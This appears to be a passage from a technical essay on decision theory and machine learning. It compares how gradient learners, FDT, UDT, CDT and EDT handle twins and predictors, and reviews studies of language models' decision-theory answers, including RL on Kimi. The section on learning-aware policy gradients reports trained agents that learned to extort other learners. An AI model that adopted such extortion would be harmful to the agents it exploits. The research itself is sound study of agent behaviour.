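
Because the weights are shared, $c = x$ and

$$J(x) = -x^2 + 3x + 1, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx} = \underbrace{-1 - x}_{\text{partial gradient}} + \underbrace{4 - x}_{\text{response term}} = 3 - 2x.$$

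The total derivative falls from 3 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so it is positive all the way. From any starting point, a learner that follows it ends up always cooperating and earns 3, as UDT and FDT recommend. (This depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator paid 8, the best shared policy would cooperate 75% of the time and earn 3.25.)

A policy shared by both twins can still learn to defect if the training program assigns credit wrongly. A natural way to train a policy against itself is to weight each player's draw by that player's own reward. Each player then contributes $-1-x$ on average, which moves the shared policy towards defection. To recover the slope of $J$, the program must also weight the twin's draw by the agent's reward. At $x = 0.5$, the agent's draw contributes −1.5 and the twin's draw +3.5, which gives the correct total of +2.

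### Two identical sets of weights

If the twin has its own copy of the weights, with its own probability $y$ of cooperating, each learner follows the derivative of its own reward with respect to its own weights, which is $-1-y$ for the agent and $-1-x$ for the twin. Both derivatives are negative, so both players learn to defect and earn 1.

If the two learners start with equal weights and follow exact gradients, their weights stay equal after every update. They run the same computation on the same numbers throughout training, yet each computes its derivative as if the other's weights were fixed. With $x = y = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.1, each learner lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.15, which would raise its reward by 0.225 if the other did not change. Because both make this change, both rewards fall from 2.25 to about 1.93.

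Each learner's calculation is correct, because changing only one agent's weights would raise that agent's reward. The problem is that training always changes both agents' weights.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the same reversal in a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code and is about to face a copy of itself. Before the copy is made, a rewrite would change both players, so CDT recommends becoming a cooperator. Afterwards, CDT treats the two as independent and recommends defecting, although the agent's preferences have not changed. In training, the derivative is $3-2x$ if taken before the weights are copied and $-1-x$ if taken after.

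Shared random numbers can hide the difference, much as seed access did in Newcomb's problem. If separately stored twins have equal weights and draw the same random numbers, they always act alike. Plain REINFORCE then gives +2, the reward of 3 after cooperation minus the reward of 1 after defection, and both twins learn to cooperate. But +2 isn't the derivative for either learner, because raising only one twin's probability of cooperating would still lower that twin's reward.

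### Why FDT cooperates in both versions

For an FDT agent, it makes no difference where the weights are. The agent works out what would happen if its decision function returned "cooperate". The twin runs the same function on the same input, so both would cooperate and earn 3. If the function returned "defect", both would earn 1.

This reasoning applies even if the twins have no causal channel between them and no common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators would still give the same answer if humans had built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently had built the other.

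Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence mostly by example, but Barnett defines it. On his reading, one thing depends subjunctively on another in three cases: when it depends causally on the other, when it follows logically from the output of the agent's decision function, and when it is the agent's own act and that output determines it. The twin's choice is an example of the second case, whether or not the twins share a memory chip.

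An FDT agent can cooperate even with an imperfect twin. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers an opponent whose decisions are 80% correlated with the agent's. When the FDT agent supposes that it cooperates, it expects the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.8. If the opponent also matches defection with probability 0.8, then with the payoffs above the expected payoff is 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. The two are equal when the chance of matching is 5/7, or about 71%. The FDT agent defects against an opponent that doesn't share its decision function, such as a CDT agent.

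But the match rate alone doesn't determine what FDT recommends. An opponent that cooperates 80% of the time regardless of the agent's reasoning also matches a cooperator 80% of the time. Against that opponent, cooperating still earns 2.4 but defecting earns 4.2. Applying FDT requires knowing how much of the agreement would remain if the agent's decision function returned a different output.

### The training program decides what depends on what

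For a gradient learner, the training program settles that question. Software for training neural networks usually lets a programmer treat a chosen quantity as a constant when differentiating. Suppose a programmer does this to the twin's probability in the version with shared weights. At $x = 0.5$ the derivative changes from +2 to −1.5, so the learner now learns to defect, even though the weights, the game and the rewards are unchanged.

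The programmer could also choose something in between. Let the program assume that the twin's probability changes by $k$ for each unit of change in the agent's. When both cooperate with probability $x$, the derivative is

$$k(4-x) - (1+x).$$

With $k=1$ this is the derivative for shared weights, and with $k=0$ it is the one for separate weights. Both twins learn to defect when $k$ is at most $1/4$, and to cooperate fully when $k$ is at least $2/3$. For values in between they settle on a mixture, and at $k = 0.5$ they cooperate two thirds of the time.

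A designer who knows that two separately stored learners are twins could therefore set $k=1$ by hand, and both would learn to cooperate. But the designer would have made the judgement that FDT requires for them, that the two run the same computation. The learner can't check this from the derivative. If the designer sets $k=1$ for an opponent that always defects, the derivative is $3-x$, and the learner learns to cooperate and earns 0.

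### A predictor trained on old behaviour

The same issue arises for a predictor that someone trains once and then freezes. In the earlier Newcomb's problem, with 10 in a full opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, suppose an agent currently one-boxes 95% of the time. A company trains a predictor on thousands of the agent's past choices. The predictor learns to forecast one-boxing every time, so it always fills the box and is right 95% of the time.

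But the predictor's forecast no longer changes when the policy does. The value is $J(x) = 15 - 5x$, the response term is zero, and the total derivative is −5. The agent learns to take both boxes and earns 15, after which the predictor is wrong every time. UDT with this training distribution as its prior also takes both boxes. The 95% accuracy applied to one policy, so it didn't show how the predictor would treat another.

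FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a predictor builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes or a simulation, and bases its forecast on that. An FDT agent has to know whether this representation still reflects the function it is now using.

Suppose the company has frozen the predictor's weights, but the predictor still runs the agent's current policy before each forecast. Then the forecast responds to the policy, the derivative is +5, and FDT one-boxes. The predictor might instead look only at who made the agent, because most agents from that manufacturer one-box. That correlation is like the one in the smoking lesion problem, so FDT takes both boxes.

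Forecasts based on an agent's past choices are harder to classify. If the agent's weights have changed since the company collected its data, the old choices came from a different function, and FDT takes both boxes. If the agent stopped learning before then, the same function produced the old choices from the same kind of input. An FDT agent that imagines returning "two-box" now must imagine having returned it then too, in which case the predictor would have learned to leave the box empty. So the agent one-boxes, although no change to its weights now could alter the forecast.

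Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about a person who wants to get fit but dislikes going to the gym. If nothing relevant distinguishes today's decision from next week's, an FDT agent assumes that whatever it decides today, it will also decide next week, so it goes to the gym. The inputs to the decision include the agent's beliefs, so they are never exactly the same on two days. FDT's formula relies on the graph $G$ to determine which differences are relevant.

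Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem gives the predictor an out-of-date copy of the agent. A researcher has stolen an AI system's original source code and may release a virus that would cost each of them \$150 million unless the system pays \$100 million. The system can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. A CDT agent sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because it can no longer affect the stolen copy. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory under which the agent reasons that the stolen copy would consider the same rewrite and reach the same conclusion, so the researcher would foresee a refusal. A derivative with respect to the system's present weights would miss this link, as it did with the Omega that simulated an agent's whole training.

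The predictor can also be frozen temporarily. If the company retrains it after every thousand rounds, the agent earns up to 15 a round until the next retraining and then only 5. Within each period, the derivative is −5. It includes the missing +10 only if the learner credits current choices with rewards received after the retraining.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

FDT can account for dependences that the derivative misses, but only by using impossible premises, such as that a function which returns "cooperate" returns "defect". In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Barnett points out that an agent could therefore "prove" that defecting would earn it any amount, including more than cooperating. FDT would then recommend defecting, even though we assumed that it recommends cooperating.

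Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to answer only a limited range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the function returned something else. People often answer such questions well enough when they notice that someone is predicting them.

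They add that CDT is in a similar position. A deterministic agent will take only one action, so a CDT agent that compares several also considers things that cannot happen. This comparison gives FDT only limited support, because although the other actions are impossible given the past and the laws of physics, a description of them need not contradict itself, and Pearl's methods give a worked-out account of how to reason about them.

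FDT's formula at least blocks Barnett's proof. Setting the function's output in the graph $G$ removes whatever determined that output before, and the agent then recalculates only what the graph shows to depend on it, so it never combines the supposed output with the fact that its code returns something else. But what the agent concludes then depends entirely on $G$, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out $G$ perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

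Barnett grants that people can often recognise these dependences without a theory, as they recognise causes. He still prefers to change the question. An agent could suppose that it uses a different decision procedure, while holding on to the knowledge that its twin uses the same one. That supposition is false, but it isn't contradictory. (It resembles FDT′, the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected.)

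The total derivative is closer to Barnett's question. As in the loan example, it needs no impossible premise, because training actually changes the policy. It measures only the effect of a small change in certain weights, as carried forward by the program's own links. For twins stored separately, the derivative gives a clear and correct answer, and following it leads both to defect.

### Differentiating through the other player's learning

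One way to include more of the other player's behaviour is to count how it learns. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, assumes that the other player will respond to the agent's policy with one or more ordinary gradient steps. The agent then differentiates its reward after those steps. For a single step of size $\alpha$ this is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\, V\big(x,\; y + \Delta(x)\big), \qquad \Delta(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y}(\text{other player's reward}).$$

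This total derivative includes the dependence through the other player's next update, not the dependence that comes from both players running the same computation. The distinction matters a great deal in the one-shot dilemma. The other player's step is $-\alpha(1+x)$ because defecting gains more against a cooperator, so the more the agent cooperates, the faster the other player learns to defect. LOLA adds $-\alpha(4-x)$ to a partial gradient that is already negative, and both players learn to defect faster than they would without this term.

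LOLA's successes come from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied this game with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Using exact gradients and an improved version of LOLA, they found that two such agents learned to cooperate if they looked only a few steps ahead.

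With many look-ahead steps, the agents did badly. A policy trained with 20 steps made a new, ordinary learner cooperate on unfair terms, so the agents hadn't simply learned to defect. Meulemans and his co-authors call this extortion, meaning that the agent rewards the learner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two such agents meet, each tries to extort the other and neither gives way. With only a few steps, the simulated learner stays close to the actual opponent, which is also trying to extort, and the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate more. With many steps, adding an ordinary gradient that treats the opponent as fixed improved the results.

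LOLA requires the other player's weights and learning rule, but the same paper's own algorithm, COALA-PG, does not. It treats a series of games as one long episode, in which the other player, an ordinary learner, updates its policy after each batch of games and the agent remembers all the games. The algorithm weights each of the agent's draws by the agent's reward in the rest of the current game and by its average reward across the whole batch in later games. It uses the batch average because the other player learns from the whole batch at once. The other player's update is part of the environment, so the algorithm credits the update's effects without differentiating through it. The agent facing a temporarily frozen predictor lacked this sort of credit across retraining.

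In experiments with recurrent neural networks and five random seeds, COALA-PG agents extorted ordinary learners and cooperated with each other, but only if their training included both kinds of opponent. When the researchers removed the ordinary learners, the remaining agents ended up defecting. To learn to cooperate, the agents needed practice against opponents whose learning they could influence, and then against opponents that resisted, so their cooperation did not come from being alike.

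Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the separate class of ordinary learners. Their agents played 100-round games, half of them against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. This adaptation within a game replaced the ordinary learner's updates, and other agents could learn to exploit it.

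Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, and under both the agents learned to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds. One algorithm was advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a model to predict the whole game, including the agent's own moves, and then gave higher probability to moves with higher estimated value. When they revealed the opponent's identity, or trained agents only against each other, the agents ended up defecting.

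They also tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only on fixed opponents learned to find the best reply within a game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that one learned to extort it. Two extorters then played each other, and both became more cooperative, within games and over training. Neither algorithm differentiates through the opponent's weights. The credited dependence is the opponent's reaction to earlier moves, an ordinary causal effect that a CDT agent would also take into account.

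### Counting similarity itself

None of these methods would help twins that meet once, in separate rooms, because the methods leave out the link between them, which is their similarity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Oesterheld and his co-authors on agents that receive a single number for how similar the other player is. Such a score can turn similarity into a causal link. If the score depends on both policies and the twin reads it before acting, a change in the agent's weights changes the score and, through it, the twin's action. The agent then differentiates the twin's response to the score. The earlier threshold still applies. Near full cooperation, the agent gains nothing from defecting if the twin's chance of cooperating falls by at least two thirds as much as the agent's.

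Someone still has to build the score into the game. Meulemans, Nasser and their co-authors instead make similarity part of the agent's beliefs. Their "embedded" agents are idealised Bayesian reasoners that predict their own actions together with everything else they will observe. They have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, whereas ordinary Bayesian agents have beliefs only about their surroundings. An embedded agent's own choice can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do, so it cooperates with an exact copy. The agent conditions on its action and does not differentiate anything.

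Their theory also suggests where beliefs about similarity might come from. Two agents may share an origin, such as the same base model, or may arrive separately at similar solutions. A prior that favours universes with short descriptions will favour those that contain similar agents, because one program used twice takes less space to describe than two unrelated programs. The paper proves that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. It also proves that embedded agents whose hypotheses include the true universe come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how it resembles the others.

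These agents cooperate for EDT's reason, not FDT's, and the authors defend EDT-like reasoning as rational for an agent that is part of its world. The objection from XOR blackmail therefore seems to apply to these agents too. Knowing that the other player has the same policy doesn't always lead to cooperation. If the twins draw their actions independently and the agent considers every value of their shared probability of cooperating equally likely, it gives its twin a 2/3 chance of matching its choice, by the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem. Cooperation requires a chance of at least 5/7 with the payoffs used here, so the agent defects.

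## A trained agent in a new problem: the same choices without the same reasoning

Suppose the learner credited every draw that mattered and started from a good initial policy, and the trained agent now one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, as UDT recommends. Suppose too that the agent is a neural network large enough to reason about predictors. The gradient adjusted its weights according to its choices and their rewards, so training would have kept any line of reasoning that led to those choices. To find out which reasoning the agent uses, we need a problem that wasn't in its training.

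### Four explanations for one record

If, during training, the predictors ran a copy of the policy and each problem offered only two actions, at least four kinds of agent would have made the same choices.

The agent might follow UDT, or it might follow CDT and believe that it could be the predictor's copy. That belief can also justify paying Omega. In Newcomb's problem with 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, a CDT agent with this belief gains 10 by one-boxing if it is the copy and loses 5 if it is the real agent. If the two are equally likely, one-boxing gains 2.5 on average.

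The agent might also have a habit, such as taking only the opaque box whenever someone mentions a predictor. Or its preferences might have changed. If it would rather the predictor had the money, it leaves the 5 behind in Newcomb's problem and hands Omega the \$100, even if it reasons by plain CDT.

Now give the agent a problem with an opaque box, a red tray holding 5 and a blue tray holding 2. The predictor puts 10 in the box if it expects the agent to leave the red tray, and it doesn't care about the blue one. It works out the agent's probabilities from the weights without running a copy, and the agent knows this. The agent may take any combination:

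| Kind of agent | What it takes | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | opaque box and blue tray | 12 |
| CDT, believing it might be a copy if one exists | everything | 7 |
| Habit of taking only the opaque box | opaque box | 10 |
| Preference for the predictor's having the money | nothing | 0 |

The test can only distinguish between the explanations it considers. A slightly different habit, "leave whatever the predictor is watching", would also earn 12. The CDT agent takes everything because it is sure that nobody has copied it. If it thought it might be a copy used to make the prediction, it would leave the red tray.

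### Beliefs that make CDT endorse the best policy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far that idea extends. They study self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which of several entities one might be. They suggest that an agent could identify with a prediction even if the predictor ran no simulation, on the grounds that only an entity's behaviour or function should matter to whether one might be that entity.

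The exact probabilities matter. Take a Newcomb predictor that is right 80% of the time because it runs a copy of the agent in 60% of rounds and tosses a fair coin in the rest. One-boxing earns 8 on average and two-boxing earns 7. A CDT agent could reason that facing the choice is no evidence about whether a copy exists. It would then assign 60% to a copy existing, split that evenly between being the copy and being the original, and put its chance of being the copy at 30%. One-boxing would gain $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ and lose $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$, so the agent would two-box. This way of dividing belief is called halfing, after a position on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice.

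The rival method, thirding, counts every choice, whether the real agent or a copy makes it. A hundred rounds contain 100 choices by the real agent and 60 by copies, so the chance of being a copy is 37.5%. One-boxing then has an expected gain of 3.75 and an expected loss of 3.125, so the agent one-boxes. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that CDT with thirding always permits the ex ante optimal policy when everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it.

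Cooper and colleagues extend this to other predictors. If a predictor in effect draws some samples from the policy and applies a rule to them, the agent can regard each sample as a copy of itself. Against the predictor that fills the box when most of three sampled runs one-box, the chance of being a copy is 3/4. Under the best policy, which one-boxes 90.8% of the time, a copy's choice decides the vote about one time in six. One-boxing therefore gains $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac16 \times 10 = 1.25$ in expectation and loses $\tfrac14 \times 5 = 1.25$. The agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to depart from the best policy.

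Some predictors don't fit this description. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of one-boxing. A pure two-boxer's box is always empty, so the predictor must leave the box empty whenever every sample two-boxes. But an agent that one-boxes half the time sometimes produces such a set of samples, and its box should always be full. Cooper and colleagues handle these cases with a theory they call "generalised generalised thirding", which requires only that the predictor's behaviour change smoothly with the policy.

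In Newcomb's problem the theory is easy to write out. Let the predictor fill the box with probability $F(x)$. The agent counts the prediction as $\rho$ copies of itself, and supposes that if it is the prediction, one-boxing fills the box with probability $\tau_1$ and two-boxing with probability $\tau_0$. The theory chooses these numbers so that $\rho(\tau_1 - \tau_0) = F'(x)$. By CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is then

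$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 10(\tau_1-\tau_0) \;-\; \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot 5 \;=\; \frac{10F'(x) - 5}{1+\rho}.$$

The numerator is the total derivative. Its response term comes from the cases where the agent is the prediction, and its partial gradient comes from the cases where the agent is real. In FDT, by contrast, the agent's decision determines both the prediction and the physical act together.

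The general theorem is that a CDT agent with these beliefs endorses a policy exactly when

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a)} \leq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the derivative measures how $J$ changes as the policy moves towards always taking $a$. Exact gradient ascent on the action probabilities can stop only where this same condition holds. So wherever such a learner settles, a CDT agent with the right self-locating beliefs would be content to stay. Cooper and colleagues prove the same for agents that observe something before acting, by treating each observation separately. An Omega that merely inspects the agent's probabilities is then no obstacle: the agent that hears the request gives a half to being Omega's prediction after heads, and pays.

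### Where the construction fails

The condition holds at the best policy, but it can also hold at others. Against the three-sample predictor, the same CDT agent also endorses the policy of one-boxing 9.2% of the time, which is the worst available, and the policy of never one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues' main example is a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who wakes twice and forgets the first waking. There the agent can endorse cooperating 88% of the time (the best policy), 36% of the time (the worst) or never. UDT would choose the best policy, whereas CDT with modified beliefs leaves the agent with whichever of these policies it already expects to follow.

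Predictors that respond discontinuously to the agent's policy cause a deeper problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one case with such a predictor, no acceptable self-locating beliefs would lead CDT to endorse the best policy. An agent's beliefs are acceptable only if it gives no weight to situations that never arise and allows that it might be any exact copy of itself that exists.

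The method also requires the copy and the agent to draw their random numbers independently. Suppose an agent can pay 1 to take either of two boxes, or decline. A predictor first runs a copy of the agent and puts 3 in a box that the copy doesn't take, choosing at random if the copy declines. With separate random numbers, the agent does best by picking a box at random, which earns 0.5 on average. With shared random numbers, any box it takes is empty, so it should decline.

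A CDT agent can't settle on declining. If it expects to decline and is the copy, nothing it does matters, because the real agent will decline anyway. If it is the real agent, each box has an even chance of holding 3, so a box is worth 1.5 and costs 1. Even a slight belief that it is real is enough to make it buy one. Plain REINFORCE learns to decline here, because declining earns 0 and buying always loses 1. An agent that came out of training still declining, and understood the set-up, could not be a CDT agent with simulation beliefs. (It could still be an EDT agent, for whom buying a box is a sign that the box is empty.)

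An agent may not be justified in holding these beliefs. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin it is. Cooper and colleagues still let the agent give some credence to being the other twin, so that it cooperates. They say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, so a critic could object that this defence of CDT works backwards from the answer. But it does show that good choices in smooth problems can rule out little about how an agent reasons.

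### Whose decision theory is in the reward

An agent's one-boxing may also come from whoever calculates its reward. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents scored by an overseer and shows that the outcome depends on what the overseer looks at. Consider Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

If the overseer sees only the action, it has to estimate the money. An EDT overseer gives one-boxing \$900,000 and two-boxing \$101,000, while a CDT overseer gives two-boxing \$1,000 more than one-boxing. The agent's action causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents both do whatever scores higher. If the overseer counts the money before scoring, its theory no longer affects the score, and the agent's own theory decides:

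| | EDT overseer | CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees only the action, CDT agent | one-box | two-box |
| Overseer sees only the action, EDT agent | one-box | two-box |
| Overseer counts the money, CDT agent | two-box | two-box |
| Overseer counts the money, EDT agent | one-box | one-box |

The CDT overseer agrees that one-boxers probably end up richer, so its most accurate estimate of the agent's winnings is the EDT estimate. But if it reports that estimate, the agent will one-box, which the overseer thinks is a mistake.

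So a one-boxer that learned from an EDT overseer's scores may be an ordinary CDT agent that wants a high score. Such an agent would take both boxes in a problem where the reward is the money itself. We can't infer from Oesterheld's result how likely this is for a trained network. He assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and applies CDT or EDT to it, and leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms.

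His earlier argument, that repeating whatever has worked leads to EDT, depends on what gets credit for the reward, as it did in Newcomb's problem. In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose the rescue is worth 100 and the driver wants 10. A learner that keeps a record for each action it takes once home finds that paying brings 90 and keeping the money brings 100. It learns to keep the money, which is the choice EDT and CDT lead to. A learner that keeps a record for each setting of its weights finds that settings that lead it to pay earn 90, while the others earn nothing because the driver leaves it in the desert. It learns to pay, which is the choice UDT leads to. Neither learner needs to represent the driver.

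### What language models answer

Language models can at least be asked about decision theory, and researchers have done so since Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems in November 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have an objectively correct answer and test whether a model understands decision theory. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. The division is useful because a model may know what CDT recommends and still disagree with it, or may favour EDT only because it gets CDT wrong.

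The second possibility is plausible. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 problems and collected 5,760 responses. On average, the models supported EDT 84% of the time. But they scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and only 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some of the apparent preference may be due to misunderstanding.

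*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test on LessWrong, found that the leading models would all take one box, smoke in the smoking lesion problem and answer "one third" in Sleeping Beauty. The post suggests that the models may have learned these answers from people who write about decision theory online. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, but one would also expect all three answers from a CDT agent that thinks it might be in the predictor's simulation.

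In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In his pilot runs, models cooperated with a twin less readily than they one-boxed, although the two problems have a similar structure. The models could be one-boxing out of a habit tied to a famous puzzle, but the result doesn't prove this because the payoffs also matter. With a million and a thousand in the boxes, one-boxing pays even if the predictor is barely better than chance, whereas cooperation may need a much closer match between the twins.

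### Training a model against its copies

A more direct experiment, from 2026, changed a model's training and then asked it about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the basic game, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the model cooperates with probability $x$ and its copy with probability $c$,

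$$V(x,c) = 2c - x, \qquad J(x) = x.$$

The partial gradient is −1, the response term is +2 and the total derivative is +1.

The experimenters used 32 prompts. Some presented the game as a story about rival market stalls or fishing boats. Others hid it in a trivial task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers per step. The training program scored each answer against the other 15 and reinforced those that beat the group's average. In the basic game, a defector always scores 17/15 of a point more than a cooperator in the same group. When crediting an answer, the method does not account for the fact that the same weights produced the others, so it follows the partial gradient, and the average reward fell during training.

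After 70 training steps the model had learned to defect, and its written reasoning had changed too. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes three of the model's answers to the market-stall prompt. At steps 1 and 35, the model argues at length that its copy will reach the same conclusion, and it holds its price. At step 70, it still identifies the other vendor as a copy, but argues that undercutting is better whatever the copy does, and that its choice can't influence the copy's because they choose simultaneously.

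The change extended to abstract questions. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. This is good evidence that the rule for assigning credit can affect a model's stated decision theory as well as its choices.

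It is weaker evidence that the model now reasons by CDT in general. Before training, none of the model's answers called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational. After training, 18 of 20 did. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, all 20 answers were no, both before and after training. A model that applied one theory consistently should give the same verdict whether or not the question mentions LessWrong.

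A changed preference would also explain much of the result. Training rewarded each answer for beating the others in its group, so the model could have learned to prefer outdoing its copies. One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought even FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setup.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trained a model with credit for a predictor's or a copy's response, or established whether the commercial models they tested had received such training. Commenters on the Kimi experiment supposed that AI companies probably train groups of cooperating agents on a shared team reward. In a symmetric game between copies, that reward would have the same effect as crediting the copy's response. Weighting an answer by both players' points adds the copy's gain of 2 to the agent's loss of 1, which gives +1, the total derivative.

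The same commenters disagreed about what a model would learn from this. One expected the Kimi effect in reverse, with training to cooperate with a twin making the model favour the theories that support doing so, which are mainly UDT, FDT and EDT. Another thought the model could just as easily learn a rule of thumb, such as considering the problem from its developer's point of view.

One could decide between them by training three versions of one model on the Kimi prompts. The first would be rewarded only for its own points, as before, and the second for both players' points. The third would learn to cooperate as often as the second by imitating answers that contain no reasoning, and would get no rewards. If the second and third then gave the same answers on DTBench, crediting the copy's response would have taught the model no more about decision theory than learning to cooperate did.

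The experimenters would also need new problems with real payoffs, because a model's stated attitudes can differ from its choices. The red and blue trays would reveal a simple habit or a wish to enrich the predictor. The two boxes with shared random numbers would distinguish UDT from CDT with simulation beliefs, and XOR blackmail would distinguish it from EDT. Finally, the experimenters could tell the model that someone fixed the prediction before its training began, using nothing that depends on its policy. A model that reasons about how the predictor responds should then take both boxes, while one with a habit of one-boxing would still take only one.
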